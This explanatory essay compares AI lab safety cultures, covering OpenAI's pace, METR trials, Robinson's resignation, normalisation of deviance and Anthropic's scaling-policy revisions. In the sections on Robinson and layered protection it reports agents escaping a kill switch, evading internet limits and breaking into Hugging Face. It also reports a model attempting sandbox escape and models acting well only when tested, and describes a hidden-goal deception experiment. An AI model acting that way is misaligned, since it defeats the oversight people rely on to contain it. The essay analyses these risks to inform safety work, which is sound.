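In *Reflections on OpenAI*, Calvin French-Owen (2025) describes habits like these at a frontier lab where he worked as an engineer for about a year. People started projects without asking permission, and teams formed around whatever looked promising. Three or four prototypes of a coding agent were circulating before the company decided to launch one.

That product was Codex, which writes and edits software. About 17 people built it in seven weeks, from the first lines of code to the public launch. They worked most weekends, and most nights until 11 or midnight. When they asked the ChatGPT team for help, two experienced engineers joined them the next day. In the 53 days after the launch, Codex produced 630,000 public pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code. That number reflects how much people used Codex, but it is weak evidence of how good the changes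 were.

The seven weeks don't include a lot of earlier work. French-Owen credits other teams with the code-running systems, training methods and data that made the sprint possible. So a lab can move very quickly once it has good tools, but somebody must have taken the time to build them. In the worked model of the careful lab and the fast lab, the fast lab neglects that investment.

French-Owen also described some technical debt. The code contained half a dozen libraries for the same jobs, the central server program had become "a bit of a dumping ground", and the automated checks on the main code failed more often than one might expect. He thought these problems were solvable and said teams were working on them. He saw many people working on practical safety risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons, and less attention to theoretical ones such as AI that seeks power. He thought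 OpenAI should publish much more of its safety work.

His account also suggests that habits may survive rapid hiring. OpenAI grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while he was there, yet he found that it still made decisions quickly and changed direction at once. One reason may be that many of the engineers came from Meta, which he remembers as having the same desire to move fast in its early years. This is one engineer's impression, and the launch he worked on was probably among the fastest projects at the company.

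### When findings come too late

Speed matters in safety research too, because a careful answer is of little use after the decision it was meant to inform. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science with a court of law. Courts exclude rumours even when they are informative, and scientists hold back until the evidence can convince people who started with different opinions. This makes their conclusions solid but slow to arrive. Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. The post argues that with AI, delays caused by such standards could get people killed.

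The post's example is a pair of trials by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In both, experienced programmers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, the programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

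By the time METR began the second trial in August 2025, the tools had improved and the design no longer worked. The trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but many others declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were leaving out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. In the remaining data, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were statistically consistent with no effect. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up by then, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

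METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which the blog post doesn't mention. METR thinks the pay cut probably contributed, but it mainly blames the programmers' higher expectations of AI.

METR is considering changes that could produce results sooner without relaxing the standard of evidence. These include shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and tests in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Lowering the standard would not have fixed the trial's problems. If METR had accepted the raw figures, it would probably have understated the benefit of AI. Asking programmers how much time they saved would have been quicker, but the first trial had shown that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

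The post's author doesn't want to abandon scientific standards either, and expects that looser rules about evidence would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation. The author hopes that researchers can reach agreement much faster than they did on climate change, since every new model gives them more to study. Cotra and Piper, in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, also suggest gaining time by spending less of it proving that today's models are safe and more working out how to tell whether tomorrow's are dangerous.

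OpenAI argues that progress in capability helps safety research. In 2023 the company said that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, because they followed instructions better and were easier to steer. Altman and Pachocki add that to make fast progress on alignment, the work of getting AI to act as people intend, researchers will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes. On this view, slowing down the models would also slow down safety work. But the same tools help researchers build stronger models, so safety could advance quickly and still fall behind capability. OpenAI has also become less optimistic about control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company as saying that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

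### The burden of proof

When the evidence is weak, a lab's decision depends on who has to prove their case. A lab that releases models unless somebody proves them dangerous will release one whose risk is uncertain, while a lab that waits for proof of safety will delay it.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought that the company's March 2025 post put the burden of proof on those who urge caution. As Nolan reports, he praised most of the post but objected to its account of GPT-2. OpenAI had attributed the model's staged release to its old belief in a sudden jump. Brundage, who was closely involved in discussions about the release, said that this belief had played no part. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered iterative deployment already. He did not object to the practice, only to how OpenAI was defending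 it. He feared that the new account made concern look alarmist, so that people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could act.

Mowshowitz defends the 2019 decision on similar grounds. Nobody knew then whether GPT-2 would do harm, and a staged release let OpenAI find out while it could still stop. The model turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't make the precaution a mistake.

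OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but it partly answered him in later statements. In April 2026 Altman wrote that the company would err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax its constraints as evidence accumulated, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer constraints. He still called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credited that worry with leading the company to iterative deployment. When David Robinson, a former safety employee, criticised that strategy in October, a spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

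OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026, when Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each new capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend mainly on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

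This is almost the opposite of what Brundage feared, but it is only a proposal. It also concerns how capable models may become, so a lab could follow it and still rush out a badly tested product. OpenAI's actions are better evidence. Anews reports that in September the company stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. OpenAI later said this had set it back against competitors.

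Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is a good strategy only if a lab also uses it to work out when to stop. He warns that releasing models as soon as they are ready can become a habit that also influences other labs' decisions. After forty releases without a disaster, staff may find it very hard to argue for holding back the next one. But OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, so it could still stop after years of frequent releases.

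## The case for rigour first

In the week that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson resigned from its safety staff because he thought the company was still far too hasty. According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* on 3 October 2026.

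People who want rigour first argue that some failures are too large to learn from, so a lab can't wait until after an accident to become careful. They can still accept that labs learn a lot from seeing their systems used.

### Robinson's argument

In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), an NPR interview, Robinson said trial and error worked well while OpenAI was making chatbots, but he thinks agents need far more safety and rigour than the company needed even a few months earlier. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it, whereas an agent acts by itself and may have done the damage before anyone notices.

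He also claims that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). This is almost true by definition, since a lab that relies on use to find faults will have users who run into them. OpenAI could agree with that and still dispute how bad the failures get. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports Robinson's view that the stakes grow with the technology's capabilities.

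Suppose that better safeguards halve the number of failures every year, while more capable models triple the damage each failure does. Total damage then rises by half every year. After four years there are a sixteenth as many failures, but they do about five times as much damage in total, so a company that counted only its incidents would wrongly think it was becoming safer.

Robinson blames OpenAI's culture. Mint quotes him as saying that the company's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". This is close to the argument about early habits, that confidence and speed made the start-up successful and its people kept both after the product had changed. He also says he should have stayed and fought for a different way of thinking, but that the pace inside the company made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former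 OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he is right, haste is hard to change because nobody has time to argue about it. People at the start-up Versity kept their disagreements quiet for much the same reason.

Robinson's evidence is a run of failed controls. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, he cites a kill switch that did not stop a rogue agent and a model that got around its limits on internet access. These failures are serious, but they don't show that OpenAI's culture was the cause. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations too, and Robinson himself says that other labs also work with too little rigour. Perhaps nobody in the industry yet knows how to contain such models, in which case changing one lab's culture would help only a little.

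### Layers of protection

Robinson wants labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which rely on redundancy, with several safeguards against the same failure. In his example, an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly ticks the wrong box, but the passengers should still be safe because the system allows for that mistake.

Redundant checks are very effective when they fail independently. If three checks each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all miss the same faults, one in ten still gets through, as it would with a single check.

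AI labs have to guard against models that may try to get past safeguards, as well as against human error. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment that holds a model during tests, in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would contain about 150 attempts. Three independent barriers that each stop nine attempts in ten would probably stop them all, but three barriers that all miss the same attempts would let about 15 through. A lab therefore gains more from different kinds of barriers, such as physically disconnecting the computer from the internet and having a person watch the logs, than from three similar pieces of software.

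More testing may also help less than it seems to. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes Robinson's worry that a model may recognise a test, behave well to get a good score, and then act differently in real use. A lab could repeat the same test many times and still miss the problem.

This is why Robinson, quoted in Mint, asks for two changes. He wants labs to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wants new science, before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. The second demand is much harder to meet because nobody can say how many years the science would take. A lab that accepted it would have to stop making its models much more capable until the science existed, not just release them slowly.

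OpenAI replied that it slows down when it needs to, and pointed to new safeguards. Mint reports that the company is working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI is also tightening security in its research and testing systems.

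The cancelled release supports OpenAI's reply, and outside evaluators could supply some of the redundancy Robinson wants. But several improvements followed the July break-in, which fits his description of a company that repairs its safeguards after they fail. He wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to Bloomberg's report, as reproduced in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. OpenAI has not promised that standard and probably couldn't.

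### How careful people drift

Robinson calls his former colleagues smart and hard-working. Barkett and colleagues explain how such people end up taking too little care by using the normalisation of deviance, a concept from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. When people breach a safety norm and no harm follows, they get used to breaching it.

Suppose a lab's rule is to give outside testers 20 days with every new model. One launch is running late, so the testers get ten days, and the release goes well. Ten days becomes the usual period. The next time the lab is in a hurry, somebody proposes five days and compares that with ten instead of 20.

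Drift doesn't require anyone to be reckless. Barkett and colleagues contrast it with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers knowingly break safety norms because they decide the benefits are worth it. If drift is the usual cause of disasters, replacing bad managers won't prevent them. Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules would be enough either, because people can drift while following every rule they have.

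They take four mechanisms from earlier research on disasters and argue that all four are at work in AI labs.

**Production pressure** gives people a reason to make safety checks as quick and painless as possible. Over time, the burden of proof shifts from those who want to launch to those who want to wait, who must show that the launch is dangerous. In AI, Barkett and colleagues trace the pressure to competition between labs and to rivalry between the United States and China. Their evidence is mostly other writers' arguments about AI races, with very little from records of decisions inside a lab. Miles Brundage similarly complained about where OpenAI had put the burden of proof, though OpenAI has since said that it errs on the side of caution.

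**False assurance from past success** means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. According to Barkett and colleagues, labs do this when they take good test scores and trouble-free releases as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. But if each release had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a lab would still have about a two-in-three chance of getting through 40 releases without one (0.99^40). If the risk were 7% per release, that chance would fall to about 1 in 18. Forty clean releases are therefore good evidence against a 7% risk but weak evidence against a 1% risk.

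Barkett and colleagues call the inference from past success to future safety logically invalid, which is slightly too strong. A clean record is some evidence of safety, but it covers only the models a lab has already released, and the next one may have new capabilities. They recommend requiring separate evidence of safety for each new generation of more capable models.

**Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, because work in a large organisation passes through many teams and each one sees only its part. A lab's red team, whose job is to attack its models, might write 30 pages about a weakness. The product team reads the summary, and the executive who approves the launch sees only that the red team has finished. Nobody has to hide anything for this to happen, unlike in the "liars' club", where engineers concealed their problems on purpose.

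Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left frontier labs and said publicly that products were taking priority, among them Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. This is better evidence of production pressure than of secrecy, because a researcher who resigns after losing an argument with the leadership was at least able to tell them about the problem.

**Erosion of independent oversight** happens when inspectors come to trust the organisations they inspect, as American aviation regulators did when they let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. AI labs already write and enforce their own safety frameworks. Barkett and colleagues add that people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind every year. The label fits AI awkwardly because AI never had strong independent oversight to erode, but the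 result may be the same, since in both cases the company judges itself.

Frontier labs may be especially vulnerable because they face all four mechanisms at once and none is much more than a decade old. Even NASA, with its mature procedures, and Boeing, with fifty years of experience with the 737, became less rigorous.

### How strong the evidence for drift is

Barkett and colleagues cite a 2023 review of 33 studies that found this drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, so it is probably common. But the review covered research that applied the concept of normalised deviance, and researchers who look for drift are likely to find some.

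Barkett and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from their three cases how often drift ends in disaster. Suppose that 100 organisations drift and three of them have a disaster. An investigator who studies only those three will find drift every time, even though the other 97 also drifted and had no disaster. To measure the danger, researchers would need to follow organisations that drifted and organisations that did not, and compare how often each group had a disaster.

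Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Researchers resigning, labs rewriting their safety frameworks and models behaving worse in use than in tests could be signs of an industry that is drifting, or of one that is learning under difficult conditions. AI labs also know much more about this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. And the theory grew out of physical engineering, where an inspector can measure how far a seal has worn away. With an AI model, it is often unclear whether strange behaviour is a warning or normal.

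Barkett and colleagues also suggest a way to tell drift from learning. Researchers could collect every revision of the labs' safety frameworks and note what happened shortly before each one. If labs are learning, their rules should change after new findings about safety, whereas if they are drifting, the rules should loosen after a rival's launch. The study would be fairly inexpensive because the revisions are public, but Barkett and colleagues leave it to future work.

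### When a lab cannot try again

The case for rigour is strongest where harm is irreversible. If each release independently has a probability p of causing such harm, the chance of it happening at least once in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per release, a lab that makes 13 releases a year has a 12% chance of causing irreversible harm that year, compared with 4% for a lab that makes four.

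That difference comes entirely from the number of releases. Careful testing should also lower the chance per release:

| Releases per year | Chance of irreparable harm per release | Chance within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1% | 12% | 48% |
| 4 | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 13 | 0.3% | 4% | 18% |

If the extra testing halves the risk of each release, the slower lab's chance of doing irreparable harm in a year falls to 2%, a sixth of the faster lab's. Over five years, the faster lab's chance is close to 50%.

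The last row of the table gives the faster lab's best defence. If the lab changes little each time, so that each release carries a risk of about 0.3%, its 13 small releases are no more dangerous than four large ones at 1% each. A lab that saves up three months of changes and ships them together is therefore safer only if it spends those months testing.

Testing also carries risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so counting only releases understates the danger. A careful lab runs more tests than a hasty one, which gives its models more chances to escape, so it needs a secure place for testing before it does anything else.

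The 1% is also invented. If the true risk per release were one in a million, 13 releases a year would carry a risk of about one in 77,000, and the benefit of fixing ordinary faults quickly could easily outweigh it. Nobody has a reliable estimate, so people who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about how fast to go.

For those who think the risk of irreparable harm is substantial, it also undermines the main argument for moving fast, which is that labs learn from their failures. Barkett and colleagues point out that investigators could identify the causes of the disasters at NASA, Three Mile Island and Boeing, and design reforms. After a large enough AI failure, it might be impossible to recover or to find out what went wrong.

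### Improvisation in small organisations

A similar argument applies to small AI safety non-profits, such as those that run courses and research programmes. Two people starting out with little money and no proof that anyone wants their programme are right to improvise. If they spent six months on systems for handling applications, they might run out of money before anyone applied.

The trouble comes when the organisation has a larger staff and steady funding but still runs its fourth programme in the same way. Staff can see and enjoy a launch, but they may not know for years whether the programme did any good. So people come to admire quick launches for their own sake, and nobody builds the systems that would let the programme reach ten times as many participants.

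An organisation whose processes keep breaking down will often hire someone to run its operations, but this may not help. If everyone else is still improvising, the new person spends every week patching things before the next deadline. This is a small-scale capability trap. Improvising has also become a habit that has outlasted the conditions that made it sensible, much as Robinson describes at OpenAI.

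The evidence here is personal experience, and the remedy is easy to overdo. Staff can spend weeks polishing a newsletter while the participant database remains a mess. Such an organisation needs to be able to tell which work deserves care, and a general preference for going slowly would not give it that ability.

### Rigour about what?

Nuclear power and aviation are awkward models for getting things right the first time. Tom's Hardware, though sympathetic to Robinson, notes that both industries learned about safety and redundancy through disasters that killed thousands of people. Much of what their experts could teach AI labs came from trial and error.

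Constantin quotes Robinson's answer that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". Some of this knowledge should transfer well. A lab can learn without a serious accident of its own that people make mistakes when tired, and that someone with a launch date to meet should not have the last word on safety. Barkett and colleagues recommend several such practices. A lab could require managers to answer safety objections in writing, and ask staff before each release to imagine that it has gone badly wrong and explain how.

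Detailed knowledge from aviation transfers much less well to AI. An aircraft mechanic's checklist is useful because engineers know how the parts fail. Nobody has a comparable list for AI models, and without a mature standard, a lab can be extremely thorough about the wrong things. OpenAI tested its long-running model before its staff used it, but the tests missed the unwanted actions. Robinson concedes much of this point by calling for new science.

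Labs may be able to learn from near misses instead of disasters. In American aviation, staff can report mistakes anonymously and without blame, and Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI. There would be plenty to report, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Asianet Newsable. But people learn from a near miss only if they treat it as a warning, and under the normalisation of deviance they take it as proof that the safeguards worked.

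Barkett and colleagues also support releasing models in stages, on two conditions. A lab should have to show that a model is safe before moving to the next stage, and the people who can halt the release should be independent of those who want to ship it. Such a lab would still learn from use, as OpenAI wants. But unlike in ordinary iterative deployment, it would have to wait when the evidence is unclear.

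## The case for a careful lab at the frontier

A lab that waits whenever the evidence is unclear may fall behind rivals that keep going. Anthropic's founders believed that a lab could start with careful habits and still keep up, and that it had to keep up to influence anybody else.

### Why the founders left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 over safety concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) reported that all seven had worked at OpenAI, often in senior posts, and that they said they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up. In effect, they bet that good habits would be easier to start in a new lab than to introduce in an existing one.

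In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps starting within a decade, and that it wasn't confident this would go well. It also believed that nobody could lead on safety through theory alone, because the research needs advanced models.

Vox gives the example of Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who was planning to train a version of Claude with a hidden goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to help the user. He wanted to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. A weak model might deceive people too poorly for the test to be useful.

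The example shows that safety researchers need capable models they can retrain. It doesn't show that their employer has to sell such models, since a rival or a government could in principle give outside researchers access. Anthropic's case for competing therefore also depends on influencing the industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes the company's size will help him steer it, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

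Anthropic hopes for what it calls a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a good practice, customers and governments come to expect it, and rivals copy it to avoid looking careless. In a race to the bottom, each lab drops checks because the others have.

### The original Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It was a set of if-then commitments. If a model could do a certain dangerous thing, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above for later, since nobody knew what those models would be like.

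GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the rule committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to go ahead.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it had hoped the policy would turn safeguards into launch requirements, so that its growing staff took them seriously. It had also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or law. Finally, it had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act, including on safeguards that no company could manage alone.

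### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

The first major revision came in October 2024, after Anthropic reviewed its own compliance. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required.

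Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months. This looks like the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe, but the company had a plausible reason, since testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it first activated level 3 safeguards, it decided that its level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from users getting round its safeguards.

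*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the complaint that Anthropic had quietly weakened its policy through changes like these. The March change partly supports the complaint. The web page mentions only a new commitment to re-evaluate the thresholds, while the changelog in the 2026 policy also records what Anthropic dropped.

### The February 2026 rewrite

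Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed that commitment. It separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

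| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are inadequate for a dangerous model | Anthropic stops training or deployment | Anthropic must delay only in two situations |
| Safeguards for future models | Required standards for each safety level | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, recommended for every developer |
| Plans for better safeguards | Requirements tied to thresholds | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and can change |
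| Reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall Risk Report every three to six months |

Both situations in which Anthropic must delay involve what the policy calls a highly capable model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a three-month lead would mean a delay of about three months.

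The second arises when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their safety or wait until it can. If even one competitor falls short, this obligation no longer applies. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

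The new version also added a requirement that Risk Reports explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with limited financial interest in the company. External reviewers must examine any report on a highly capable model if its public version leaves out important information. These reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish their criticisms.

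One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models appear before such trials finish.

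Political opinion had also turned against regulation, and governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. On the day of the announcement, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of Claude, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

Finally, a single company might find the higher levels impossible to reach. RAND, a research organisation, says in a report cited by Anthropic that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that if one careful lab stopped at that point, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened.

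### What the new version has required

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it made the policy stricter by giving the trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it weakened its commitment to internal openness, a founding habit that can be hard to keep when there are many more people to trust. It had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) guarantees this for only 200 employees, partly because the company is growing. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal cuts.

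Anthropic has met at least one of its public goals. In February it set out to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding when it set the goal, so it wasn't trivial, but the company judged the result itself.

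The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was a harder test. Anthropic counts it as met if it observes or expects two years' progress in one year, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. If algorithms and computing power together normally increase the effective scale of training ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would increase it 81-fold.

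On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met this threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) writes that the company plans at this point to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats from people or models, and pursue ambitious security research. These are substantial measures, but Anthropic doesn't have to pause development while it completes them. It can still choose to pause, and later that month it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

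### Whether a careful entrant adds to the race

A new competitor, however careful, gives other labs a reason to hurry. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak complains that the statement never discusses the strong incentives the company and its staff would have to accelerate, or why other labs would pay attention to the company's safety work. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

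Anthropic would reply that others will build these systems anyway, so it is better to have a careful lab among the leaders. A hypothetical example shows what this reply depends on. Suppose four labs each have a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful fifth lab with a 1% chance joins them:

| Situation | Risk at each of the four labs | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No fifth lab | 4% | 15% |
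| Fifth lab joins, others don't change | 4% | 16% |
| Fifth lab joins, others copy its checks | 3% | 12% |
| Fifth lab joins, others hurry to keep up | 5% | 19% |

The fifth lab's own care hardly matters compared with its effect on the other four. The lab makes the world safer only if it lowers their risk, but a reduction from 4% to just under 3.8% would be enough.

There is some evidence that others have copied Anthropic's safety practices. Within a few months of its first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies later installed filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons, and California, New York and the European Union now require or expect frontier developers to publish frameworks. However, Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and rivals may have had other reasons to act. They could also have copied its checks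 while hurrying to keep up with its models, and the hurry would partly offset the benefit of the checks.

Anthropic also feels pressure to race, by its own account. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

### When commitments become costly

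Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy looks like strong evidence that a company's promises last only while they are easy to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. He credits the company for saying so before it acted against them. In a second post that week, he calls the new version a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

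Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes at Anthropic, argues that the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals work better. He has a point about specificity, because a rule written in 2023 for models nobody had seen was likely to require some of the wrong things, and following it rigidly could waste effort that would do more good elsewhere. Anthropic also says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would easily comply, which would have been less honest.

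But Anthropic could have set better goals without giving up its general promise to stop. It gave up that promise mainly because its rivals might not stop, which was just as likely in 2023, when it made the promise. The old policy's achievements all came at level 3, where Anthropic says the burden was reasonable. The company rewrote the rule before the more demanding levels applied, so nobody knows whether a written commitment can restrain a lab when the burden is heavy.

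### Starting again elsewhere

Founding a new lab resets a culture only once. On the first day, the founders can choose colleagues who share their views, and they have no old code or angry customers. Once they need money and computing power, they take on investors and deadlines and face the same pressures they left behind. They may also bring old habits, as French-Owen thought engineers from Meta had done at OpenAI.

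People who leave one lab and are disappointed by the next can leave again, but each new lab has further to go to catch up. The lab they quit also becomes less cautious when cautious people leave. David Robinson has said he should have stayed at OpenAI and fought.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) tried to escape the pressure by having nothing to sell. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

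Investors backed SSI even though it had no product. It raised $1 billion within four months and about $8 billion in total, according to Singh in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced an investment and a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). By then SSI had spent two years quietly pursuing a new research direction.

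SSI seems to have come under pressure anyway. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI had just over 50 staff and that some investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. Gross had already left for Meta. According to Globes, one investor said SSI would release its first language model by the end of that month, but no release appears to have followed.

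SSI has shown that a lab can raise billions without selling anything, but it hasn't shown that this approach produces a safer model. Until it publishes more, rivals have little to copy. SSI also gives up what other labs learn from users, so if it does go straight to superintelligence, its first release will be its largest step and the one where a mistake would be most serious.

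## The case that competition decides the pace

SSI had nothing to sell, and its investors seem to have pressed it anyway. Some people think this is typical. In their view, rivals, investors and governments set the pace, any lab in the same position would behave in much the same way, and a lab's habits mostly result from its circumstances. A lab with plenty of money and a long lead tests its models thoroughly, and its staff come to think of themselves as careful people, but the thorough testing soon ends if the lab loses its lead.

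Karpf (2026) takes roughly this position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation matters because it changes what is profitable. He gives little weight to the good intentions of people like Dario Amodei, partly because Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei warns about.

Competition could decide the pace in two ways. Labs might cut corners in response to their rivals, or individual labs might never change while the ones that cut corners become more common. Researchers have built a mathematical model of each.

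### When teams cut safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so any increase in safety reduces a team's speed by an equal amount.

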